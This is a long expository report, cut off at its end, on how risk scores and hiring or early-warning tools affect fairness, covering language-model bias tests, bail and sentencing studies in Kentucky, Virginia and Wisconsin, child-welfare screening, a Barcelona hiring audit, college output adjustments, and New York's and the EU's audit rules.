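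Few developers run such checks. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies in one narrow field, found that 35% of them had tested their model on data from a centre that had not supplied training data. Only 14% had audited fairness, and none had tested a correction for unfairness on new patients as they arrived.

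### Short tests of language models

Language models face a similar shift when developers test them with short artificial questions and people then use them for longer tasks. *Bias in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Kristian Lum and colleagues, compared the two for stereotypes about gender and occupation. It adapted three standard measures of bias in short replies to more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories and exercises for people learning English. The model that was least biased on a short test was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance.

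Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a comparable problem in hiring in a 2025 paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove racial and gender gaps in its decisions about which candidates to interview. Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, despite the instruction not to discriminate. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so an employer that checked only for bias against Black candidates or women could have missed them. The models' written reasoning before each decision showed no sign of the bias.

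A different correction did carry over to realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks used simple made-up examples to find the patterns of internal activity that represented race and gender in a model, and neutralised those patterns while the model made decisions. This reduced the gaps in the realistic prompts to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The result fits the X-ray study, where models that held less information about a patient's group also stayed fairer in new hospitals. The systems Karvonen and Marks tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. An employer using a current model would need to repeat the test with its own prompts and job descriptions, and test again whenever it changed the prompts, the job descriptions or the model.

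## What happens between the score and the decision?

An employer that repeats these tests learns which candidates its model prefers, but in many firms a recruiter then decides whom to interview. Judges and social workers also see a score and make up their own minds. The final gap between two groups therefore has two parts:

gap in decisions = gap if staff always followed the tool + effect of their departures from it

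Suppose a hiring tool recommends interviews for 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 10 percentage points. If recruiters also interview another 5% of the women, whom the tool did not recommend, the gap falls to 5 points. If they instead reject a quarter of the women it recommended, the gap grows to 20 points.

### Bail by telephone in Kentucky

American pretrial hearings last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), so judges have little time to weigh a score against anything else. In Kentucky, judges decide over the phone. A court employee interviews the arrested person, calculates a risk score and describes the case to a judge within 24 hours. The checklist that Kentucky adopted in March 2011, reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), has 12 yes-or-no questions about matters such as past convictions and missed court dates.

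A defendant who already has a case pending gets 7 points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a missed court date and a history of drug or alcohol abuse add 2 points each, for a total of 13, the highest "moderate" score. An earlier felony conviction would add 1 point and make the defendant "high" risk. Judges hear only the level (low, moderate or high), so they can't tell a 13 from a 6, which is also "moderate".

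In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, so that they would pay nothing to leave jail. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had allowed release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, not below 14.

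In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) compared decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. White defendants gained more than Black defendants, largely because judges in rural areas, where most defendants are white, became more lenient than judges in the cities. Once Stevenson accounted for each court's own trend, she found no remaining effect of the law on the racial gap.

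A gap like this can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose rural judges release 60% of each group and urban judges release 40% of each. If 80% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants appear before rural judges, the state releases 56% of white defendants and 46% of Black defendants.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group. Across 142,089 cases, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated white and Black defendants in the low-risk and moderate-risk categories about equally. Afterwards, white defendants in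 these categories were about 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although both groups got the same recommendation.

Differences between judges again accounted for most of the racial difference. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. On average, a judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded 4.1 points less. This may be because elected judges expect more criticism for leniency in racially mixed places. But the relationship is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so it could reflect some other difference between urban and rural areas.

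Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the judges' departures from the recommendation added 6 points.

### Why a recommendation changes anything

Kentucky's judges could already ask for the risk level before June 2011. If they cared only about predicting what a defendant would do, a recommendation based on the same level should have made no difference. Albright suggests that it changed who would get the blame. In this model, a judge compares two expected costs:

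cost of release = P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = P(detention) × cost of detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct (a new arrest or a missed court date), for which the judge would suffer 10 units of blame. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would be a penalty of 3 units for the judge. The judge's expected penalty is then 2 units for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it. If this reduces the judge's share from 10 units to 6, the expected penalty for release falls to 1.2 units and release becomes the better choice for the judge, even though the defendant is no less risky.

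The law increased release without money bail by about half among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. But it also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some judges may have been hearing them for the first time. Albright (2025), in a later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself increased release by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the cut-off. It also had a clear effect on people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low risk without a score. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than pass on a prediction, though nobody measured blame directly.

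### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores at a later stage, when judges sentence people convicted of felonies. The state wanted to divert many low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after courts adopted the scores. The study covered tens of thousands of felony convictions between 2000 and 2004, according to the Washington Informer.

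The scores influenced judges. Offenders who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended. Sentences got shorter for lower-risk offenders and longer for higher-risk ones, which left the overall use of incarceration for nonviolent offences unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

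Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises a risk score considerably. Judges, however, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. After courts introduced the scores, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences became 12% longer. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

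When the judges were lenient towards the young, they were choosing between two aims of sentencing, and their choice had a drawback. According to the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), following the scores strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for young people.

Some judges may not have known they were making this choice. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the risk tool they used, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. A judge who believes in leniency for the young but doesn't know that youth raises the score may give a 19-year-old a longer sentence because of the defendant's age.

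Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across Virginia, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high score. In Kentucky, the gap grew because judges with more Black defendants followed a lenient recommendation less often. Getting judges to rely more on a tool could therefore narrow the gap in Kentucky but widen it in Virginia.

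Even more unexpectedly, Virginia's separate score for sex offenders reduced their incarceration and average sentences, although the state had designed it to permit longer sentences for those at high risk and offered no reductions for the rest. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, much as the legislature's recommendation did in Kentucky.

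### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Neither state randomly assigned the tool to judges or defendants, so something else that changed at the same time could explain some of these effects. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a defendant's Public Safety Assessment. This widely used pretrial tool adds up points for nine risk factors, including past convictions and missed court dates.

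In the first 1,891 cases, seeing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences.

These were early results from a single county, and the differences between men and women were only suggestive. The trial is still the strongest evidence here that adopting a risk score can change very little in a court.

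### Screening calls about children

Staff seem to have made better use of scores in child protection. When somebody in Allegheny County reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has also given screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. The score depends largely on the predicted chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home, so the target variable is partly a record of the authorities' own past decisions.

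In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed the workers who made them. If the county had relied on the score alone, it would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The workers' decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. Workers said they considered the whole situation, including the details of the allegation, and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

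After the paper came out, the county sent the researchers an updated data set with different instructions for preparing it. They reran every calculation and published an extended analysis the same year. Some smaller results changed, but the main result was still that the tool on its own would have made more unequal decisions than the workers did.

The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that workers investigated the right families. A worker who dismisses a high score may spare a family a needless investigation or leave a child in danger, and it's often impossible to find out which.

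Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a trial of a similar tool at another American child protection agency, randomising whether workers could see the score when they discussed a report. When workers could see it, fewer children later went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in the agency's involvement with families narrowed. Yet the workers did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score may have freed workers to concentrate on other information in the report.

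The two teams agree that workers can make decisions fairer while often disagreeing with the score. Cheng and colleagues compare workers using a tool against the tool alone, and they describe the tool as a source of disparity. Grimon and Mills compare workers using a tool against workers without one, and in their trial the tool reduces disparity. Both results can be correct. If the racial gap were 20 points with the tool alone, 12 with workers alone and 9 with both, adding either one to the other would narrow the gap. The trial gives better evidence about cause and effect, but an agency that wants to replace its screeners with software should give more weight to the Allegheny figures.

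### Seven stages of hiring in Barcelona

Hiring often involves several decisions in a row, and a gap can open at any of them. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The audit, published in August 2026, covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, and the process has seven stages:

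1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms.
4. The analyst searches a commercial platform called TalentClue.
5. The platform returns the profiles that match.
6. The analyst reviews them and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and makes the final choice.

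Software does much of the work in the fourth and fifth stages, and people do the rest. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they use these filters.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists were less equal. Galdón-Clavell divides the women's shortlisting rate by the men's, as lenders do with approval rates, and uses the American four-fifths guideline as a benchmark, though Spanish and EU law set no such threshold.

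| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in the jobs with the lowest pay and the shortest hours, and worse in the others. Combining the jobs can hide this. For example, if 70% of women's entries and 30% of men's were for part-time jobs, the shortlisting rates for part-time and full-time jobs would combine to 11.2% for women and 11.8% for men, a ratio of 0.95, which looks harmless.

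Some gaps between men and women appeared when analysts narrowed the matching profiles to a shortlist. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates who matched a vacancy but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were 70.7% of the matches, their share rose by 4.9 points. The gap also varied with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women.

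Over the five years, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, but the overall rate also fell, from about 18% to about 9%. If the rates for men and women had both halved, the gap would have fallen to about 3.3 points with no change in the ratio between them. The further fall to 1.3 suggests a real improvement in the ratio, but the records can't show what caused it, and nobody had documented a deliberate attempt to fix the problem.

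The audit's biggest weakness is its lack of data on candidates' qualifications, skills and experience. If men in the €15,000 to €24,000 band more often had the experience that employers asked for, some or all of the gap could reflect the job requirements. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose which vacancies to match people with, but this doesn't rule out differences in experience. The audit also can't show how much of the gap comes from the candidates, the platform or the analysts, and it makes no claim about causes.

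The candidate's gender is also missing from 24% of the records. The agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist, so the near-equal figures for hiring may be less reliable than those for shortlisting. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records.

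Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. The paper concludes that organisations need continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, a service that such firms can sell. This interest doesn't undermine the shortlisting rates, which are simple counts. But it calls for more caution about the claim that it is "the rule, not the exception" for equal totals to hide unequal stages, because evidence from a single agency can't establish that.

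### When does discretion narrow a gap?

Three of these studies give enough information to separate the effect of the tool from that of the people using it.

| Decision | Groups compared | Gap if staff had obeyed the tool | Actual gap | Effect of departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without money bail, Kentucky | White and Black defendants | 3.3 points | 9.3 points | +6 |
| Incarceration, Virginia (increase after scores arrived) | Defendants under 23 and older ones | 15 points | 4 points | −11 |
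| Child welfare investigation, Allegheny County | Black and white children | 20 points | 9 points | −11 |

The figures for what would happen if staff followed the score are all hypothetical, and the three gaps concern different things, so their sizes are not comparable. Their directions are more informative. In Virginia and Allegheny County, staff departed from the score for reasons specific to the case, which tended to favour the group that the score treated more harshly. Virginia's judges thought youth should count in a defendant's favour, and Allegheny's screeners knew details of the allegation that the tool did not have.

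In Kentucky the departures depended much more on which judge took the call. A defendant's county has little to do with the risk of misconduct that the recommendation was meant to address, but it is strongly correlated with race. Discretion tends to widen a gap in any institution where offices differ in how closely they follow a tool and the groups are unevenly spread among the offices. Training individual judges to avoid racial bias would do little to reduce the gap, because they may already treat Black and white defendants in front of them alike. The state would have to make the counties' practices more similar.

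Discretion also adds to disparity when staff are lenient more often with one group than another at the same score, as judges were in the Virginia courts where scores had the most influence. Statewide averages can hide this. A high rate of departures from recommendations is not a reliable warning sign. In Harris County, Texas, judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, and a federal court found that the county's bail decisions were arbitrary in practice. Virginia's judges also rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations for diversion, but at least some of their departures followed a principle they could have defended in public.

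To tell principled departures from arbitrary ones, an institution needs to know what the tool recommended, what the staff member decided and why. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, even if it was only two words. Barcelona Activa's analysts didn't record their search terms or why they rejected a candidate, so the agency can't tell whether they were correcting the platform's bias or adding their own.

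## What can an institution do about a system it bought?

Better records would show Barcelona Activa what its analysts did, but not why the platform returned some profiles and left out others, because the supplier keeps its matching rules secret. Many institutions are likewise responsible for decisions that rely on software whose design they can't inspect or change.

### What the contract leaves

Colleges often buy early warning systems, which predict which students will fail to finish their courses so that advisers can contact them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contract usually divides control. The supplier chooses the target variable, the inputs, the training data and what the model optimises, and generally forbids the college to inspect or alter the model. The college controls the data it sends in, the threshold for flagging a student and the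 work of its advisers. It also receives the scores and can compare them with its records of who finished.

A college can't predict how new input data will affect a model it can't inspect. Adjusting the model's outputs has more predictable effects, so researchers often recommend it to institutions in this position.

Public bodies also buy these systems under rules that governments wrote for goods and basic services. Cheap subscriptions and donated software can escape review altogether, and an agency can't negotiate better terms for a system that nobody has recorded. State auditors were concerned that New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

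### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested whether adjusting the outputs works. They could not experiment on an Ontario college's live system, so they built a replica from 168,550 records of students starting their first semester. They treated the replica as a black box, applied six published adjustments to its outputs, and measured the results on 42,138 records not used for training.

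In the paper, a "positive" is a student whom the model expects to succeed. A "false positive" is therefore a student who won't finish but whom the model doesn't flag, so no adviser contacts them. A "false negative" is a student whom the model flags but who would have finished anyway.

Before any adjustment, the model flagged 24% of domestic students and 8% of international ones. In every group studied except the smallest, it flagged between about 8% and 25% of students, which McConvey and colleagues considered roughly what advisers could handle. Among students who did not finish, the model missed 44% of domestic students and 56% of international ones.

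One of the six methods, called reject option, changes only the uncertain predictions:

1. Find every student whose predicted chance of finishing is between 40% and 60%.
2. Decide which group is disadvantaged.
3. Among these uncertain cases, predict success for the disadvantaged group and flag everyone else.
4. Leave all other predictions alone.

For the second step, the researchers' version treated the smallest group, international students, as the disadvantaged one. The model already predicted that they would succeed more often than domestic students, and the gap in predicted success grew from 16 to 21 percentage points. A more complicated method that also used group size to identify the disadvantaged group changed predictions for 706 students, all of them international. The share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 77%.

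McConvey and colleagues call international students the advantaged group because the model predicts success for more of them. But a prediction of success also takes a student off the advisers' list. This spares students who are coping a needless and possibly stigmatising flag, but it leaves struggling students without help. The college therefore has to decide whether a flag is mainly a burden or a benefit before it can say which group the model treats worse.

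Another method sets a separate threshold for each group to make the rates of predicted success equal:

1. Choose the share of each group that the model should expect to succeed. McConvey and colleagues chose 50%.
2. Rank the students in each group by their predicted chance of finishing.
3. Set the group's threshold so that half the group scores above it.
4. Flag everyone below the threshold.

This flagged more than half of both groups. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

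The table compares these results with a second run of reject option, in which McConvey and colleagues favoured the group with the lower rate of predicted success. Each cell gives the figure for domestic students first and international students second.

| Adjustment | Flagged | Missed, among those who did not finish | Flagged, among those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% | 8% / 2% |
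| Reject option, favouring the smaller group | 29% / 8% | 38% / 58% | 12% / 2% |
| Reject option, favouring the group with lower predicted success | 21% / 12% | 50% / 46% | 5% / 4% |
| Equal rates of predicted success | 53% / 56% | 16% / 9% | 37% / 50% |

The second run of reject option did much better than the first. It made both error rates nearly equal for the two groups and flagged slightly fewer students in total than the original model. On these figures, the college would miss about 500 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer international ones. The college might reasonably reject that trade, but the adjustment moves advisers' attention towards international students, whom the model had served badly.

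The large number of flags under equal rates also came from the target rate the researchers chose. The unadjusted model flagged about 18% of all students, and a college could use the same method to flag 18% of each group. So the experiment shows that equal rates can overwhelm advisers if the target is set carelessly, but not that they have to.

The result for men and women is more worrying, because one method made the model recognise successful men and women almost equally often by predicting success for nearly everybody. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the numbers on the college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

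No adjustment clearly helped the smallest group, students whose gender was unknown or recorded as neither male nor female. The test data included only 42 of them, too few to measure the model's errors precisely. The researchers abandoned a seventh method, which works only for two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing for a single comparison.

All of these results come from one college, and the researchers can't check whether their replica makes the same predictions as the live system. They also adapted several of the methods, sometimes heavily, so a poor result isn't always evidence against the original method. The exact percentages will differ elsewhere, but the risk of favouring the wrong group should exist wherever a buyer applies a ready-made correction without checking its assumptions.

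No adjustment could fix the target variable either. The college counts students as unsuccessful whether they fail the course, transfer, or run out of money, but an adviser may be able to help only some of them.

### New York's audit law

A law can require buyers to find out how a system treats different groups. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial decision software. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares groups by race, sex and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

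The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one will need an audit. This rule takes account of how the tool is used, but it also lets each employer decide whether the law applies to it. The audit itself may still ignore how the tool is used, because the rules don't specify whether it covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

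For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker would, for audits and notices. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

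Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The penalty for ignoring the law is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues found in published reports, only nine were below the four-fifths guideline.

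*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a less reassuring result from a larger collection, in which 53% of the 116 audits contained at least one ratio below four-fifths. Both results can be right, because an audit reports many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below four-fifths.

Most of these audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, a ratio of 0.83. If another 50 applicants did not state their race and all of them were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be between 33% and 67%, and the ratio between 0.56 and 1.11. When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths. When they assumed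 that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure was 28%.

An audit may not describe the employer that publishes it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if one employer interviews the top tenth of candidates and another the top half. When real data are scarce, auditors may use test data instead, and some scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator.

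Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. That December, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

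The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it now has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Better enforcement makes penalties more likely, but it won't change what an audit has to measure.

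The law also doesn't solve the buyer's basic problem. It applies to employers, most of which lease their software. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the model or its training data.

### How Europe divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both the vendor and the buyer of a system. It classes systems used in employment as high-risk. Galdón-Clavell reports that a simplification package agreed in May 2026 extended the compliance deadline for these systems to 2 December 2027.

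Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the supplier must manage risks, examine its training data for bias, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after the sale. It must also give the buyer instructions that explain the system's limits, including, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The buyer must follow those instructions, assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it in use and keep its logs. Where the buyer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. Public bodies must also assess how most high-risk systems would affect people's rights before first using them.

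This fits the division of control much better than New York's law does, because the party that designs the model is responsible for the design. It still gives buyers no general right to inspect the training data or have the model retrained, and the supplier's full technical file is for regulators. A buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties, so it needs to know whether adjusting the outputs counts as a substantial modification. How well the arrangement works will not be clear until the duties apply.

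### What would give buyers more control?

Buyers have the most leverage before they sign a contract. McConvey and colleagues want contracts to require information about the training data and the choice of inputs, regular audits, remedies when disparities exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. A single college may be unable to get these terms, because a few large companies dominate the market and the college may have nobody who can evaluate their claims. Ontario's 24 public colleges could bargain together and share the cost of an expert. An outside inspector would also help, since American lenders tested their models largely because examiners might ask about them.

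The wording of the limit also matters. If a contract required only that the model recognise successful men and women equally often, a supplier could comply by predicting success for nearly everyone. The college should also limit the share of struggling students missed in each group and the total number of flags.

A college may find it easier to negotiate access for testing than access to the design, because testing would reveal much less than handing over the supplier's model or training data. The college can already calculate error rates from its own scores and records, but it can't find out what caused a gap. If the supplier let it submit altered records, it could submit the same student's record twice with different postcodes and see whether the score changed. One of the six methods originally relied on such queries, and McConvey and colleagues had to replace them with estimates from a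 model of their own.

Monitoring needs even less cooperation, because the buyer has most of the necessary records. It can compare flags, staff decisions and outcomes by group every term, and notice changes that a yearly audit would miss. But Barcelona Activa has no record of the candidates the platform left out of its search results, so it couldn't learn from monitoring whether the platform overlooks some groups. A buyer therefore needs a contract that gives it the data monitoring requires. It also needs the power to demand a repair or stop using the system if it finds a problem.

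An institution's remaining option is not to buy the system. Some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools because of Local Law 144 even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Refusing a tool doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, because human recruiters may be more biased than the tool, and no law requires employers to measure and publish the recruiters' bias.

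For a college, the case for refusing is stronger. McConvey and colleagues cite limited evidence that contacting flagged students reduces dropout, and research suggesting that more capacity to help can do more good than better predictions. Before signing, the college could work out how many advisers the licence fee would pay for, and run a trial to see whether a call from an adviser helps students finish.

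## How is fairness studied inside a particular institution?

A trial would show whether calls from advisers help students finish, but not why advisers call some flagged students and not others, or what students make of the call. Researchers have other methods for those questions, and the methods need very different kinds of access. An auditor can work from a file of scores and outcomes alone, while a fieldworker may spend months in the advisers' office without seeing that file.

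### Audits of records

An audit of records measures how scores, decisions and mistakes differ between groups. Each person's score, treatment and later outcome are usually in separate databases. ProPublica obtained its Broward County files through public-records requests (Christin, 2020, *The ethnographer and the algorithm*). It matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. A wrong match can link one person's arrest to another person's score. If matching is less accurate for one group, the audit may show a gap in error rates that the scoring tool didn't cause.

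A public body can also refuse much of what a researcher asks for. *How We Did It*, from the investigative journalism network GIJN, describes Amnesty International's roughly two-year investigation of the fraud models of Denmark's welfare agency. The agency handed over partly blacked-out documents but refused to share its code and data, which it called too sensitive and too useful to fraudsters. When Amnesty asked for the models' results by demographic group, the agency replied that it held no such data and that it overwrites its records of high-risk cases, which means that nobody, including the agency, can audit its past flags.

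The documents did reveal some of the inputs. One model checks for "atypical" living arrangements, and another scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. These inputs are good evidence that the models could burden migrants more than other people, but they don't show whether the models did, or by how much. The Danish authorities disputed parts of Amnesty's findings. Amsterdam's compromise, in which officials ran the journalists' code themselves, at least produced error rates.

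Even complete records lack some outcomes, because an institution often sees an outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and the police re-arrest 140 of them. Nobody knows what the other 300 would have done, so the re-arrest rate if the judge had released everyone could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. If courts assign cases at random, data from a more lenient judge can narrow the range. For example, if that judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants and the police re-arrest 200, the range is 20% to 30%. If a court detains one group more often, the range for that group is wider, which makes any comparison of error rates between groups less certain.

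Helping a student can change the outcome that the model predicted. If a college flags a student as likely to drop out and an adviser helps the student finish, the records show a false positive. Good advisers therefore make a model look inaccurate. If they help women more effectively than men, the model will appear to wrongly flag women more often.

### Randomised trials

A trial can separate a tool's effects from what would have happened anyway by letting chance decide who gets the tool and then comparing outcomes. The choice of what to randomise depends on how cases affect one another. In Dane County, chance decided whether the judge saw a defendant's assessment. But a judge who reads assessments in half of all cases may learn which facts improve a score and apply that knowledge to the other half. This spillover makes decisions in the two halves more alike, so a small measured effect doesn't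 prove that the tool made little difference.

Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose that, in a trial, a school counsellor gets risk scores for half of the pupils and spends more time with those pupils and less with the rest. Graduation rises from 70% to 74% among pupils with scores and falls from 70% to 68% among the others. The estimated effect is the 6 percentage point difference between the groups, although the school's overall graduation rate has risen by only 1 point.

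Researchers can avoid most of this by randomising whole schools. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran such a trial of dropout warnings in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with the warnings had slightly less chronic absence, but the warnings had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Schools in the larger trial struggled to put the warnings into practice, so its one-year results may greatly understate what the warnings could achieve.

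Randomising schools also costs precision, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar results. The usual correction is:

effective sample = n/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of pupils, m is the number per school, and ρ measures how alike pupils at the same school are, from 0 (no more alike than pupils chosen at random) to 1 (identical). With 520 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.05, a trial of 38,000 pupils is as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,400.

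A trial requires more from the institution than an audit does, because officials must randomly assign who gets an intervention they may already believe in. A trial can also end too soon to detect later changes. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits after the bail law changed, which a six-month trial would have missed.

### A cut-off in Wisconsin

When nobody will randomise, researchers can sometimes use a cut-off in the rules instead. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that estimated each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses records for about 215,000 pupils whose graduation results were known. The system sorted these pupils well, as nearly 97% of those it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with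 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk.

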